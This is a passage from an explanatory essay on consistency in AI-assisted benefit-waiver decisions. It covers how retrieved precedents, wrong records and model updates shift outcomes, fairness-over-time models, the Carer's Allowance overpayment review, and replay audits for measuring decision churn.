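Past outcomes also have less influence when the past cases are less similar to the request. In a later run, Yao and colleagues sometimes replaced the near-copies of the request with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching the outcomes then moved approvals by 9.0 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 42.7 for the request's own near-copies. The facts of the past cases still moved approvals in the opposite direction, by 22.3 points compared with 29.0. A search that returns loosely related cases could therefore do little to make an agency's decisions consistent and still make good requests look worse.

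These results all come from single decisions on short fact sheets about refunds and claims, using requests that DeepSeek had sometimes approved and sometimes refused. When the team tried 72 other cases, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always refused, switching the precedents' outcomes moved approvals by only 4.0 points, although those precedents again came from other requests. A hardship file would be longer and messier than anything in the experiment, but near-copies are probably common among overpayment files.

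### What happens when the record is wrong

A model that follows recorded outcomes will also follow wrong ones. Yao and colleagues built a store of 468 past cases under their invented policies and reversed the outcomes of a quarter of them. For each of 34 borderline requests, a keyword search picked three cases to show to DeepSeek. Its decisions moved 18.3 points towards the errors when the researchers reversed cases at random, and 40.2 points when they reversed the cases the search ranked highest. Taking the majority of four runs hardly helped, because all four used the same wrong records.

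As a remedy, they had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the stored outcome, and showed the new answer in place of the old one. They aimed to remove at least 70 per cent of the shift that random errors caused. The four versions they tried removed an estimated 31 to 50 per cent, and each of those reductions could have been due to chance. But that measure also counted the checking model's own mistakes. In an additional analysis of only the movement towards the wrong records, less than 10 points of shift remained in every version, even when the errors were in the highest-ranked cases.

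Checking also changed decisions when the store contained no errors. Between 21.6 and 30.4 per cent of decisions differed from those made with the stored outcomes, compared with 14.7 per cent when the researchers reran the same input. Only one of the four versions produced clearly more differences than a rerun.

Deciding a stored case again makes sense when it has one right answer, but Ms A's case has two lawful ones. If the June version reread her file and decided to refuse, Mr B's file would appear next to a refusal the agency never issued, and the check would have erased the one decision he could rely on. For discretionary cases, the agency could instead compare the stored outcome with the letter it sent and have an official look for legal mistakes.

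### Can models distinguish and overrule?

A past decision should have less influence when the new case differs from it in a way that matters. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find such differences, using the 1990s program CATO's factors for trade-secret disputes. Each of the 253 problems paired a new case with a precedent, listed four factors for each case, and included a chart of the broader concerns that each factor supports.

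Every model listed without error the differences that could weaken the precedent. The models that reason before answering scored from 65 to 92 per cent when they had to judge whether a particular difference could be emphasised or played down. When they had to find all the significant differences in a pair of cases, the scores fell to between 11 and 34 per cent.

A difference was significant in this test if nothing else in the other case could take its place. Suppose Ms A had reported her overpayment promptly and a later claimant had not. Prompt reporting supports the broader point that a person acted honestly. If the later claimant had returned an earlier overpayment without being asked, that would support the same point, so the difference would not be significant. A model that finds every difference but can't identify which ones matter could distinguish almost any precedent with an explanation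 that looks thorough.

The scoring was strict, since an answer that listed one difference too many counted as wrong. The models date from mid-2025, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. An agency may not need a language model for this step. Zhang and colleagues worked out the correct answers with an ordinary program that applied fixed rules to the factors and the chart. An agency with such a chart could do the same, and use a language model only to find the factors in the file.

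A precedent should have no force once the responsible body has overruled it. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier cases, and asked them to name the overruled cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73 per cent of the 236 answers right and GPT-5 got 71 per cent. Some wrong answers named only one of several overruled cases or a case that the opinion merely cited, and a few named cases that were not in the text.

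The researchers also named the overruled case and asked the models to confirm that the newer case had overruled it. GPT-5 did so 75 per cent of the time, while Gemini answered "unknown" for more than half of the pairs. Both models always rejected the reverse claim, that the older case had overruled the newer one, but they could have ruled that out from the dates alone. Older opinions were harder for GPT-5, which identified the overruled cases in 82 per cent of opinions since 1954 but in 35 per cent of those from before 1882.

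These models are also from mid-2025, and half of the opinions ran to more than 17,000 words, far longer than a waiver decision. An agency can avoid most of the difficulty by recording in the store whether each decision still stands. Once an official had decided to depart from Ms A's waiver, the search could omit the waiver or show the departure next to it. The experiment does not show when a model should depart from a precedent on its own initiative. Such a departure would be a change of policy, which somebody at the agency would have to adopt.

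A model also has to determine how strongly a precedent binds and which part of it counts. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists both among the problems AI would have to solve before it could reason reliably as a judge. Courts separate the reasoning a decision rests on from remarks made in passing. If Ms A's letter had mentioned in passing that she was ill, a model might treat illness as the reason for her waiver, and treat Mr B's case as different because he is healthy. The agency could prevent this by storing the reason for each decision separately from the rest of the letter.

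A language model can give precedent more weight than judges do. For *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. Students given the same materials had responded the same way, but professional judges had been influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like the judges, but none worked.

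*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) calls the model a formalist and argues that AI should support human judges, not try to replicate them. Mr B might prefer the formalist. But the result comes from one older model and one kind of dispute, and it is hard to apply to waivers. A judge in a criminal appeal is supposed to set sympathy aside, whereas the facts that arouse sympathy in a hardship case, such as rent that a person can't pay, are often the ones the law tells the agency to consider.

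### Do models stick to their own earlier answers?

If an agency processes many files in one conversation to save money, the model sees earlier decisions without having to search for them. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how this affects 12 models, using about 84,000 responses. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready for use or whether an online comment was appropriate. They answered each question in a fresh conversation and also after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers had been mostly yes, mostly no or evenly mixed.

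In 15.3 per cent of comparisons, the model's most frequent answer over ten tries differed with and without the history. Some of those differences would have been due to chance. The shift was more than twice as large on questions where a model had been most uncertain as on those where it had always given the same answer. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. Yao and colleagues tested for a similar effect with refund requests. DeepSeek approved borderline requests 9.4 percentage points less often after deciding three clearly good ones in the same conversation than after deciding three clearly bad ones, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

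This kind of influence has little to do with precedent, because the earlier files need not resemble the new one. Whether Mr B got his waiver would depend partly on who was ahead of him in the queue, as asylum decisions did in the study of American immigration judges. Temkit's simplest recommendation is to start a new conversation for every item. An agency that did this could still show the model Ms A's case, but only if a search had found it similar to Mr B's.

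A model may also see its earlier answer to the same question, for example when a claimant appeals. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. Gemma chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and gave a final answer. It changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1 per cent when the choice was visible. When the choice was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer.

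Yet the same model was too easily moved by disagreement. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes's rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

which still favours the original answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice, in a way that this rule does not justify.

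Estimating a city's latitude is very different from judging hardship, but both tendencies could cause problems in an appeal. If the agent reconsidered Mr B's case with its own refusal in the input, it might uphold the refusal merely because it was there. If he wrote back to insist that the agency was wrong, he might win merely because he insisted, and someone who accepted the first letter would lose out. The agency could avoid the first problem by leaving the refusal out of the input. The tendency to keep an earlier answer might protect Ms A's waiver if the agent looked at her file again, but it would not help Mr B when the agent first decides his case, because there is no earlier answer about him to keep.

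### What Mr B could expect if the search finds Ms A's case

On the figures assumed earlier, the June version would grant Mr B a waiver 45 per cent of the time, so his case is a close call. Ms A's case is also almost identical to his. Yao and colleagues found that recorded outcomes had a large effect under those conditions, so showing the model her waiver would probably improve his chances considerably. It would not guarantee him a waiver. DeepSeek still refused more than a quarter of the time when it was shown three approvals of weaker requests.

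His chances would also depend on the other cases the search returned. If those were waivers for people with higher rents and no savings, he might seem well off by comparison. Ms A's case shouldn't have that effect because her facts match his, although the experiment did not include exact matches. A refusal on similar facts would count against him. If three other cases ranked above Ms A's, the model would not see her waiver.

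Case Law Grounding would make the agent follow the cases it had sorted, but it would not make Ms A's case decisive. Suppose the model found 11 of the 15 retrieved cases relevant, and 7 of those were refusals of people whose finances were somewhat better than his. The count would go against him by seven to four, because the method gives the closest case extra weight only in a tie. The method is closer to the German idea of a settled practice than to a rule that one past decision can determine the next.

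If the agent refused him despite Ms A's waiver, its letter might not give the real reason. But if the agency had kept a copy of the model's input, the copy would show that the model had been given her case. The agency could not then claim that it had been unable to find her decision, and an official reviewing the refusal could compare the two files.

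## What does consistency cost while an agency is still learning?

An agency that follows its decision to grant Ms A a waiver will repeat it in thousands of later cases, whether or not it was right, and in March nobody may have known whether it was. Whether people in her position can repay 1,200 euros in instalments is partly a question of fact, and the agency can find out only by checking later how they got on. Its earliest decisions are therefore its least informed, and under a strict duty to follow precedent they also bind it for the longest time.

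Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, model this conflict mathematically. They compare two duties of consistency and work out how much a decision-maker loses under each when it has to act before knowing which decisions are good.

### Two duties of consistency

Cases arrive one at a time. For case t, c_t stands for the facts and x_t for the decision, a number between 0 and 1. In the waiver example, x_t can be the share of the debt the agency waives. The distance d(c_t, c_s) measures how much cases t and s differ, and K sets how much difference in treatment a given distance can justify.

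Fairness across time requires, for every pair of cases t and s,

|x_t − x_s| ≤ K · d(c_t, c_s).

Fairness in hindsight compares each case only with earlier cases s, and sets only a lower limit:

x_t ≥ x_s − K · d(c_t, c_s).

Suppose income is the only relevant fact, and every 100 euros of monthly income justifies a difference of up to 10 percentage points in the share of debt waived. The agency has waived half of one person's debt, and the next person earns 200 euros a month more. Under fairness across time, it must waive between 30 and 70 per cent of the second person's debt. Under fairness in hindsight, it must waive at least 30 per cent and may waive all of it.

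Mr B's claim would succeed under either duty. His file matches Ms A's, so the distance between them is zero and he gets at least what she got. The duties differ only when the agency wants to treat a later claimant better than an earlier one. If it had refused Ms A, fairness across time would oblige it to refuse Mr B, while fairness in hindsight would let it grant his claim.

### Why early mistakes can cost so much

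Regret, the standard measure of the loss from ignorance, is the total value the agency would have achieved over T cases if it had known the facts from the start, minus the value it actually achieved. Gupta and Kamble's benchmark is the best rule that treats similar people similarly, so their version of regret measures the loss from having to learn and excludes any loss from equal treatment itself. The average loss per case falls towards zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but never shrinks if regret grows in proportion to T.

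Gupta and Kamble (2018) prove, in an earlier version of the paper, that under fairness across time regret grows in proportion to T in all but trivial situations. Suppose two possible states of the world call for different decisions in some kind of case, and the agency cannot yet tell which state is the true one. Whatever it decides in the first such case will be wrong in at least one of the two states. It must then make the same decision in every identical case, even after the evidence has shown that the decision was a mistake.

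Fairness in hindsight leaves a way out, because the agency can start low and move up. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, works as follows:

1. The agency lists the possible states of the world and gives everyone the same small waiver, ε.
2. After each case, it calculates how probable each state makes the outcomes so far. It continues until one state makes them more than T times as probable as every rival does.
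3. It then treats that state as the truth and applies the best fair rule for it, except that nobody gets less than ε.

The algorithm always satisfies fairness in hindsight, since everyone gets the same at first and nobody gets less later. The difficulty is choosing ε, the size of the initial waiver. A tiny waiver may reveal little about what waivers do, which prolongs the cautious phase. The agency learns faster from a large one, but must then grant everybody at least that much, even if it finds that waivers are a waste.

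The best compromise depends on how quickly the information from each case dries up as ε shrinks. If it shrinks like ε^M, the cautious phase lasts for roughly (log T)/ε^M cases, and the permanent minimum costs up to T·ε afterwards. Setting ε = 1/T^(1/(M+1)) balances the two, and regret is then at most of the order of

T^(M/(M+1)) · log T.

When an agency learns as much from small waivers as from large ones, M is 0 and regret grows only like log T. As M rises, regret becomes closer to proportional to T. Gupta and Kamble also prove that, in the worst case, no method that is fair in hindsight can do substantially better.

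### An example with 10,000 debts

Suppose 10,000 people in the same position each owe 1,200 euros, and the agency can waive any share x. Either waivers help, and each euro waived does one euro more good than it costs, or they don't, and each euro waived does one euro less. After each decision, the agency checks how the person is coping. It gets a good sign with probability 50 per cent plus x/2 if waivers help, and 50 per cent minus x/2 if they don't. After a 10 per cent waiver, that means 55 against 45. (This adapts an example of Gupta and Kamble's in which M is 2.)

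Under fairness across time, everyone gets the share that the first person got. If that share is half, the agency loses 600 euros per person whichever state is true, or 6 million euros in all. With any other share, the agency would lose more in one of the two states.

The agency can use the algorithm under fairness in hindsight. The table shows the expected losses for four opening waivers. These figures exclude the risk that the agency draws the wrong conclusion, which adds at most about 1,200 euros.

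| Opening waiver for everyone | People decided before the agency is sure | Loss if waivers help | Loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60 | about 1,860 | €2.1 million | €0.6 million |
| €90 | about 830 | €0.9 million | €0.9 million |
| €120 | about 460 | €0.5 million | €1.2 million |
| €240 | about 115 | €0.1 million | €2.4 million |

With an opening waiver of 90 euros, the agency loses about 0.9 million euros in either state. That is 90 euros per person, compared with 600 under fairness across time. With 100,000 people, the best opening waiver and the loss per person would both be about 46 euros, while the loss per person under fairness across time would still be 600.

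An agency with no duty of consistency would do far better than either. It could waive the whole first debt, lose at most 1,200 euros, and then be certain to get the sign right. Fairness in hindsight rules this out, because one full waiver would entitle the other 9,999 people to the same.

The totals also don't show how the loss is distributed. If waivers help, the entire loss falls on the first 830 or so people, who each repay 1,110 euros that they should have kept. And if the agency could only waive all or nothing, as in Ms A's case, the only cautious way to start would be to refuse everyone and see who fell into arrears.

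A rule against becoming less generous sometimes adds almost nothing to the value lost while learning. Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, study problems where the best decision is somewhere in the middle and value falls smoothly on both sides. Their method raises decisions in careful steps because the rule would prevent it from going back if it overshot. For one or two groups of people, its regret (the total value lost compared with always making the best decision) grows roughly like √T, where T is the number of cases. That is also the best possible rate without the rule. For less well-behaved problems, they cite other work in which the rule raises the growth from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4). At 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, this increases regret from about 464 to 1,000.

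### Where the assumptions break down

All these results take the measure of similarity as given. Gupta and Kamble acknowledge that it is hard to agree on one, partly because facts that look neutral, such as a postcode, can stand in for membership of a protected group. They cite research in which the algorithm has no complete measure, and an auditor reports pairs of people whom the algorithm treated too differently. A complaint like Mr B's could serve the same purpose.

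The model also requires that everyone affected prefer decisions to change in the same direction. Waivers meet this condition, since nobody wants to repay more. Building permits meet it only if the neighbours don't count, because applicants want the council never to become stricter and neighbours want it never to become laxer. If the council owed both groups fairness in hindsight, it could become neither stricter nor laxer, which for identical sites amounts to fairness across time. Pollution permits raise the same problem with higher stakes, because an early, overgenerous decision harms people who were never party to it.

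The assumption that the agency can always be as generous as before fails when housing is scarce. If a city gave flats to the first hundred applicants with moderate need, it could not promise one to everyone with the same need who applied later. Treating x as the chance of getting a flat in a lottery does not solve this, because the chance has to fall when more people apply. Waivers also cost public money, but an agency can usually absorb the cost of one more.

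Asylum meets some of the conditions, since applicants all want the same thing and there need not be a quota. But a cautious start would mean refusing people whom the law protects, possibly with fatal results, and the authorities may never find out what happened to the people they deport. Also, when a war in a country ends, people from there may no longer need protection, but a rule against becoming stricter would make the authorities decide as if the war were still going on.

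They could reply that conditions in the country are among the facts of a case, so distinguishing is the right way to handle a change in them. That seems correct, and it would also work for waivers if, say, a new grant made repayment easier. Gupta and Kamble would not accept the date alone as a difference, because they do not consider the passage of time a valid reason to treat similar people differently. But an agency often notices that its old practice has stopped working before it can say what has changed. Salem and colleagues list learning under these duties in a changing world as an open problem.

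### When is an old question worth reopening?

Economists have asked a related question about courts, which also learn from cases and have limited time. *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) models a court trying to find the threshold that separates conduct it should permit from conduct it should not. The court can investigate a case fully, at cost C, and learn which side of the threshold the case falls on. Or it can decide by comparing the case with past ones, which costs nothing but causes a loss L if the decision is wrong.

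The court in this model always relies on precedent to some extent, because when a new case is very close to an old one, a mistake is too unlikely to justify an investigation. In the middle of the uncertain range, under the simplest assumptions, a guess is wrong half the time, for an average loss of L/2. If C is greater than L/2, the court eventually stops investigating and leaves some errors in the law permanently. Otherwise, it keeps learning until it finds the threshold.

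Such a court will sometimes treat identical cases differently, and Baker and Mezzetti's numbers show how this could happen to Ms A and Mr B. Suppose hardship depends on the share of income spent on rent. The agency has established that people at 20 per cent can repay and people at 80 per cent cannot. It investigates anyone between 40 and 60 per cent and treats everyone else like the nearer of the two known cases. Ms A, at 62 per cent, gets a waiver without an investigation. The agency then investigates someone at 58 per cent and finds that they can repay. It now investigates only between 64 and 74 per cent, so Mr B, also at 62, is treated like the person at 58 and has to repay.

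The agency could give Mr B a good reason for refusing him. It never looked closely at Ms A's finances, and it has since learned something about people very like her. Fairness in hindsight would still forbid the refusal. Baker and Mezzetti conclude that treating like cases alike is not always a good idea, but their model gives equal treatment no value of its own, because the court in it cares only about errors and costs. In the published version, they add that inconsistencies become less likely as the court learns.

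Cheap software should make investigation more attractive by lowering C, though the effect may be small. A language model can reread Mr B's bank statements for a few cents, but the agency needs to learn whether people like him manage to repay, and somebody has to follow them up to find out.

A decision-maker bound by precedent has more reason to investigate before setting one, because it will be stuck with any mistake. *Learning While Setting Precedents* (Chen and Eraslan, 2020) compares a decision-maker who may ignore past rulings with one who must follow them even after finding out that they were wrong. The bound one investigates more at the start and less later, when it often could not act on what it learned, and some errors become permanent. Binding precedent can still leave society better off if investigating takes little effort compared with what is at stake, at least when society's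 welfare depends only on the quality of the rulings. The model assumes that a single investigation reveals the whole truth, so it overstates how effective early care would be in judging hardship. The finding still supports putting more effort into investigating the first few hundred waivers than later ones.

Both models assume a decision-maker with stable aims. Gennaioli and Shleifer, in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, instead assume that judges change the law to suit their own preferences, even though doing so is some burden to them. Overruling then produces unstable rules that rarely become efficient. An agency whose AI model is repeatedly updated could behave more like those judges than like Baker and Mezzetti's patient court. The June version refused Mr B because it weighs files differently, and the agency had not learned anything about hardship from an investigation between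 March and June. Freedom to depart from precedent is valuable to an agency that is learning, but an update alone is not evidence that the agency is learning.

### Change with notice, and precedents that expire

An agency can limit the harm from a mistaken precedent by changing its practice for future cases only. Ms A keeps her waiver, and the new practice covers people who apply after a date the agency has announced. If Mr B applied before that date, he gets a waiver too.

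Suppose that, in the example with 10,000 debts, the agency may become stricter, but only after it has honoured the old practice for another 100 cases. It can now risk waiving the first debt in full. If it then learns that waivers don't help, it loses 1,200 euros on each of 101 people, or about 121,000 euros, compared with 0.9 million under fairness in hindsight. The cost of a mistake now depends on the length of the notice period, not on how many cases follow. In practice, the agency would need more than one case to learn whether waivers help, so the loss would be higher, but the same logic applies.

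Giving notice of a change may lead people to rush to apply under the old terms. This is a bigger risk with building permits than with overpayments, which most people don't see coming. The agency could limit the protection to people who had already applied or had arranged their affairs around the old practice.

Letting precedents expire, which looks like a simpler solution, may never free an agency with many near-identical files from an early decision. Gupta and Kamble describe an earlier proposal, by Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause, that requires similar treatment only for people who arrive within a fixed number of periods of each other. If precedents last six months, Ms A's waiver in March governs a case in April, which governs one in May, and so on. The practice set in March continues as long as a matching case turns up in every window and the agency follows the rule. To prevent this, an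 expiry date would have to run from the first decision and lead to a real review by an official.

Salem and colleagues suggest letting the permitted difference grow with time. If the agency could reduce waivers by 5 percentage points for each month since an earlier case, a full waiver in March would guarantee at least 85 per cent in June. (Making K grow with time in the original formula would not work for identical files, because K multiplies the distance between them, which is zero.) A gradual reduction avoids treating two people very differently because they applied a day apart. Gupta and Kamble's objection still applies, since Mr B would get less than Ms A merely because he came later, which is a poor reason compared with a finding about instalments.

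### Reopening old refusals

Fairness in hindsight protects people when their cases are decided, but it doesn't help those whose cases were decided before the agency learned what works. If the agency in the example learns that waivers help, it can go back and waive the remaining 1,110 euros for each of the first 830 people. That would make up for most of what they lost, but not for a home that somebody had to give up in the meantime. Finality is not a major obstacle, because here it mainly protects favourable decisions such as Ms A's.

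The British government is making a correction of this kind on a large scale. Carer's Allowance is a benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone and earn no more than a set amount. When earnings vary, eligibility can depend on how officials average them. A minister acknowledged that guidance at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did not accurately reflect the law on averaging from April 2015 to September 2025, in a statement on Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (2026). An independent review led by Liz Sayce had found that systemic problems, not individual error, caused the overpayments, according to Carers UK (2026).

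The department began reassessing cases on 13 April 2026. It expects to review more than 200,000 and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, about one in eight. The government has provided £75 million for the exercise over three financial years, or up to £375 for each case reviewed and about £3,000 for each carer who benefits. For comparison, Carer's Allowance overpayment debt was £251.7 million in 2023-24, according to the National Audit Office.

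Officials made these errors consistently, and no AI agent was involved. Someone who compared two carers' files might have found no difference in treatment, because the same faulty guidance governed both. Roughly 25,000 carers' debts may change, which is about 2,400 a year if spread evenly over the decade. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of cases would look much like this in practice, because the same mistake recurs until somebody corrects the guidance.

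Carers do not have to apply, which matters because people whom an agency refused years ago are unlikely to hear that its practice has changed. In most cases DWP already holds the information it needs, and it will contact the other carers. But Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review* (2026) says that the review should take two years and, citing the Guardian, that DWP is meanwhile still pursuing the same claimants for their debts. The review also does nothing for people whose overpayments arose from DWP's other failings.

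An agency has a weaker duty to reopen refusals that were lawful. DWP had got the law wrong, whereas an agency that becomes more generous within its discretion has only changed its mind. If it had to pay earlier claimants every time it improved, it might decide not to improve. In the example, an agency that learned late that waivers help could owe money to thousands of people. It could reasonably start with those still repaying, because they need no refund and their hardship continues.

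## How can consistency be audited when the model is replaced?

A new model version can decide many files differently without anyone having chosen the differences. The agency may therefore not know what has changed or whom the change affects, as it would if it had decided to become more generous. Average accuracy reveals very little about individuals, but Sheng and Lu (2026) observe in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that people judge each new release almost entirely by it.

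*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) shows why a gain in accuracy does not reveal how many decisions have changed. Suppose an old model is right in 90 per cent of cases and its replacement in 91 per cent. At best, the new model keeps every right answer and corrects one error per hundred cases, so one decision changes. At worst, the two models never err on the same case. The new one then corrects all ten old errors per hundred cases and makes nine of its own, so 19 decisions change. The actual number can fall anywhere between these extremes.

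Predictive churn is the share of cases that the two models decide differently, which here is 1 per cent at best and 19 per cent at worst. Churn is possible because very different models can perform about equally well on average but disagree about individuals, which is called predictive multiplicity.

Disagreement among equally good models, known as multiplicity, can give early warning of which decisions an update may change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which such models disagreed often included most of the cases that changed when they updated a model. An agency could therefore run several comparable models on its files before choosing one, and flag the cases where they disagree as ones that may change at the next update. However, the researchers studied classifiers that they had trained themselves, and language models may behave differently.

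Churn counts corrected mistakes and new mistakes alike. The negative flip rate counts only decisions that go from right to wrong, but researchers calculate it in two ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of cases, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of cases the old model got right. If the old model was right on 800 of 1,000 files and the new model gets 40 of those 800 wrong, the rate is 4 per cent by the first method and 5 per cent by the second. An agency comparing suppliers' figures needs to know which method each supplier used.

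Neither version of the rate would include Mr B. His refusal and the waiver he would have received in March were both lawful, so nothing went from right to wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that when a question has several acceptable answers, a model can switch between them without producing a positive or a negative flip.

### Attempts to prevent and predict flips

In 2021, researchers at Amazon studied the owner of a large collection of stored predictions who does not know the right answers and keeps getting access to better models. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, proposed spending a limited budget on the cases whose answers were most uncertain. One of their rules then changes a stored answer only if

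P(new answer is right) / P(old answer is right) > cost of a new error / benefit of a correction.

With two possible answers and a cost ratio of 10, the owner must be about 91 per cent sure of the new answer before changing the old one. On image-recognition tests, this approach introduced far fewer negative flips than the alternatives at competitive accuracy. A benefits agency could use one ratio for withdrawing a benefit and another for granting one it had refused. Finality would usually prevent it from withdrawing a waiver like Ms A's, which is equivalent to a very high ratio, but it could set a low ratio for reopening an old refusal.

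Echterhoff and colleagues tried to prevent flips through training. They gave the new model an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts its behaviour for one task. During training, the adapted model imitated the ordinary new model wherever it predicted the next token correctly, and the old model wherever it did not. This cut negative flips by up to 40 per cent, for example when they moved from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2, both released in 2023.

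In August 2026, Sheng and Lu looked for signs that a particular answer would flip when a model was updated. They tested updates in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The possible signs included the new model's confidence in its answer and how much the old and new versions differed in the probability they gave the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming.

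Even the best signs were weaker in realistic conditions. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 at picking out negative flips among the questions the old model had answered correctly (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An agency rarely knows which of the old model's decisions were correct, and across all the questions the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

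The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on programming tasks. An agency that sent caseworkers only the files its model was least certain about could therefore miss many flips.

Sheng and Lu tested open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and they switched off explicit reasoning. Checking for their signs also requires access to a model's internals, which companies do not provide when they sell access through an interface. A waiver decision looks like a multiple-choice answer, but it comes after pages of reasoning, so it is hard to say which of their results would apply.

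### Replaying old files

Since no known sign reliably predicts flips, the agency has to run both versions on real files and look. A replay audit could have six steps:

1. For each decision, the agency keeps everything that went into it: the claimant's documents, the rules and prompts in force, the model version and its settings, and the past cases that the search retrieved.
2. It draws a stratified sample, which means sorting the archive into groups, such as clear and borderline files, and sampling from each.
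3. It replays each file several times on the old version to measure how often that version disagrees with itself.
4. It replays the same inputs the same number of times on the new version.
5. It compares the decisions file by file and counts the changes in each direction.
6. People judge the flips without knowing which version made which decision.

The first step may go further than European logging duties require, and it is easy to get wrong. If the agency keeps the claimant's letter but not the retrieved cases, a replay in June will search a precedent store that has grown since March. A changed decision could then come from the new model or from the new precedents. To tell which, the agency can replay each file once with the original retrieved cases and once with a fresh search. The fresh search must exclude the file's own record. Otherwise the software would show the model Ms A's waiver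 as a precedent for her own case, making the new version look more consistent than it is.

Stratified sampling ensures that the audit includes enough unusual files, but the agency must then weight the results by each group's share of the caseload. Suppose 90 per cent of its files are clear and 10 per cent are borderline, and it replays 500 of each. If the outcome changes for 2 per cent of the clear files and 16 per cent of the borderline ones, it changes for 9 per cent of the sample. The estimate for the whole caseload is only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 16 = 3.4 per cent.

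When a supplier controls the old version, the agency can replay files on it only while it is still available. It would be safest to run these replays soon after that version goes into use and store the results, so that the agency has a baseline even if the supplier withdraws the version at short notice.

### Ninety changed decisions in a thousand

Suppose the agency replays 1,000 files in the same mix as its caseload, so that no weighting is necessary. A single run on each version gives these results:

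| | June version waives | June version refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March version waives | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| March version refuses | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

Replacing the model changed 90 decisions, so churn is 9 per cent. Of the 600 people to whom the March version would have granted a waiver, one in ten now gets a refusal. The overall waiver rate fell by only 3 percentage points, from 60 to 57 per cent, which a manager might put down to chance.

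McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether the changes lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 910 files with the same outcome and uses only the 60 that went from waiver to refusal (b) and the 30 that went the other way (c):

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

If changes in both directions were equally likely, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time and reach 10 about once in 600 audits. The June version is therefore almost certainly stricter. The sample is too small to determine precisely how much stricter, since the waiver rate across the whole caseload could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from about 1 to 5 points.

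But the test does not detect churn when equal numbers of decisions change in each direction. If 45 had changed each way, the result would be zero. An agency should therefore report the churn rate alongside the test result.

The audit should also report how many of the changed decisions could be due to ordinary run-to-run variation. If two runs of the March version disagree on 40 of the 1,000 files, such variation could account for fewer than half of the 90 changes. It would not explain the 30 extra refusals, because it moves about as many files towards a waiver as towards a refusal.

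The reviewers then read the 90 files. Suppose they find that the June version corrected 30 mistakes, such as loans that the March version had misread as savings, and made 12 new ones, the negative flips, which are 1.2 per cent of all the files. In the other 48 files, both outcomes were lawful. If 40 of these 48 are refusals of people with high rents, the update has moved the threshold for hardship, and an official must decide whether to adopt the change.

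The reviewers should also read some of the 910 files with unchanged outcomes. Two versions can share a mistake, especially one that comes from the agency's instructions, and comparing them would not reveal it. For example, yearly replay audits would have missed the faulty guidance on carers' earnings for a decade.

### Separating real change from noise

Running each version of the model once per file is a crude way to measure consistency. Results vary between runs, which can produce a flip when the model has not changed or hide a real change. For example, the old version might grant a waiver on a file in nine runs out of ten and the new version in only six, yet a single run of each could grant it both times and show no flip.

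In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) deals with this by adapting a method from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index. Psychologists use it to judge whether one patient's score has changed by more than the test's own imprecision. Cacioli treated each question in a test as a patient, and ran it ten times on each of two model versions. The index for a question is

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right answers from the old and the new version. S combines the measurement error of the two versions:

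S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − r).

SD is the standard deviation of the shares across all questions, and r is the reliability, measured by how closely the two halves of the runs agree. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

For waivers, p can be the share of runs that grant the waiver, so nobody has to decide which outcome was right. Suppose SD is 0.45 and r is 0.98 for both versions. Each SEM is then about 0.064, and S is 0.09. If the old version grants a waiver in eight of ten runs on a file and the new version grants it in three, the index is −0.5 / 0.09, or about −5.6, which counts as a reliable change. A drop from eight to seven gives an index of about −1.1, which is too small to count.

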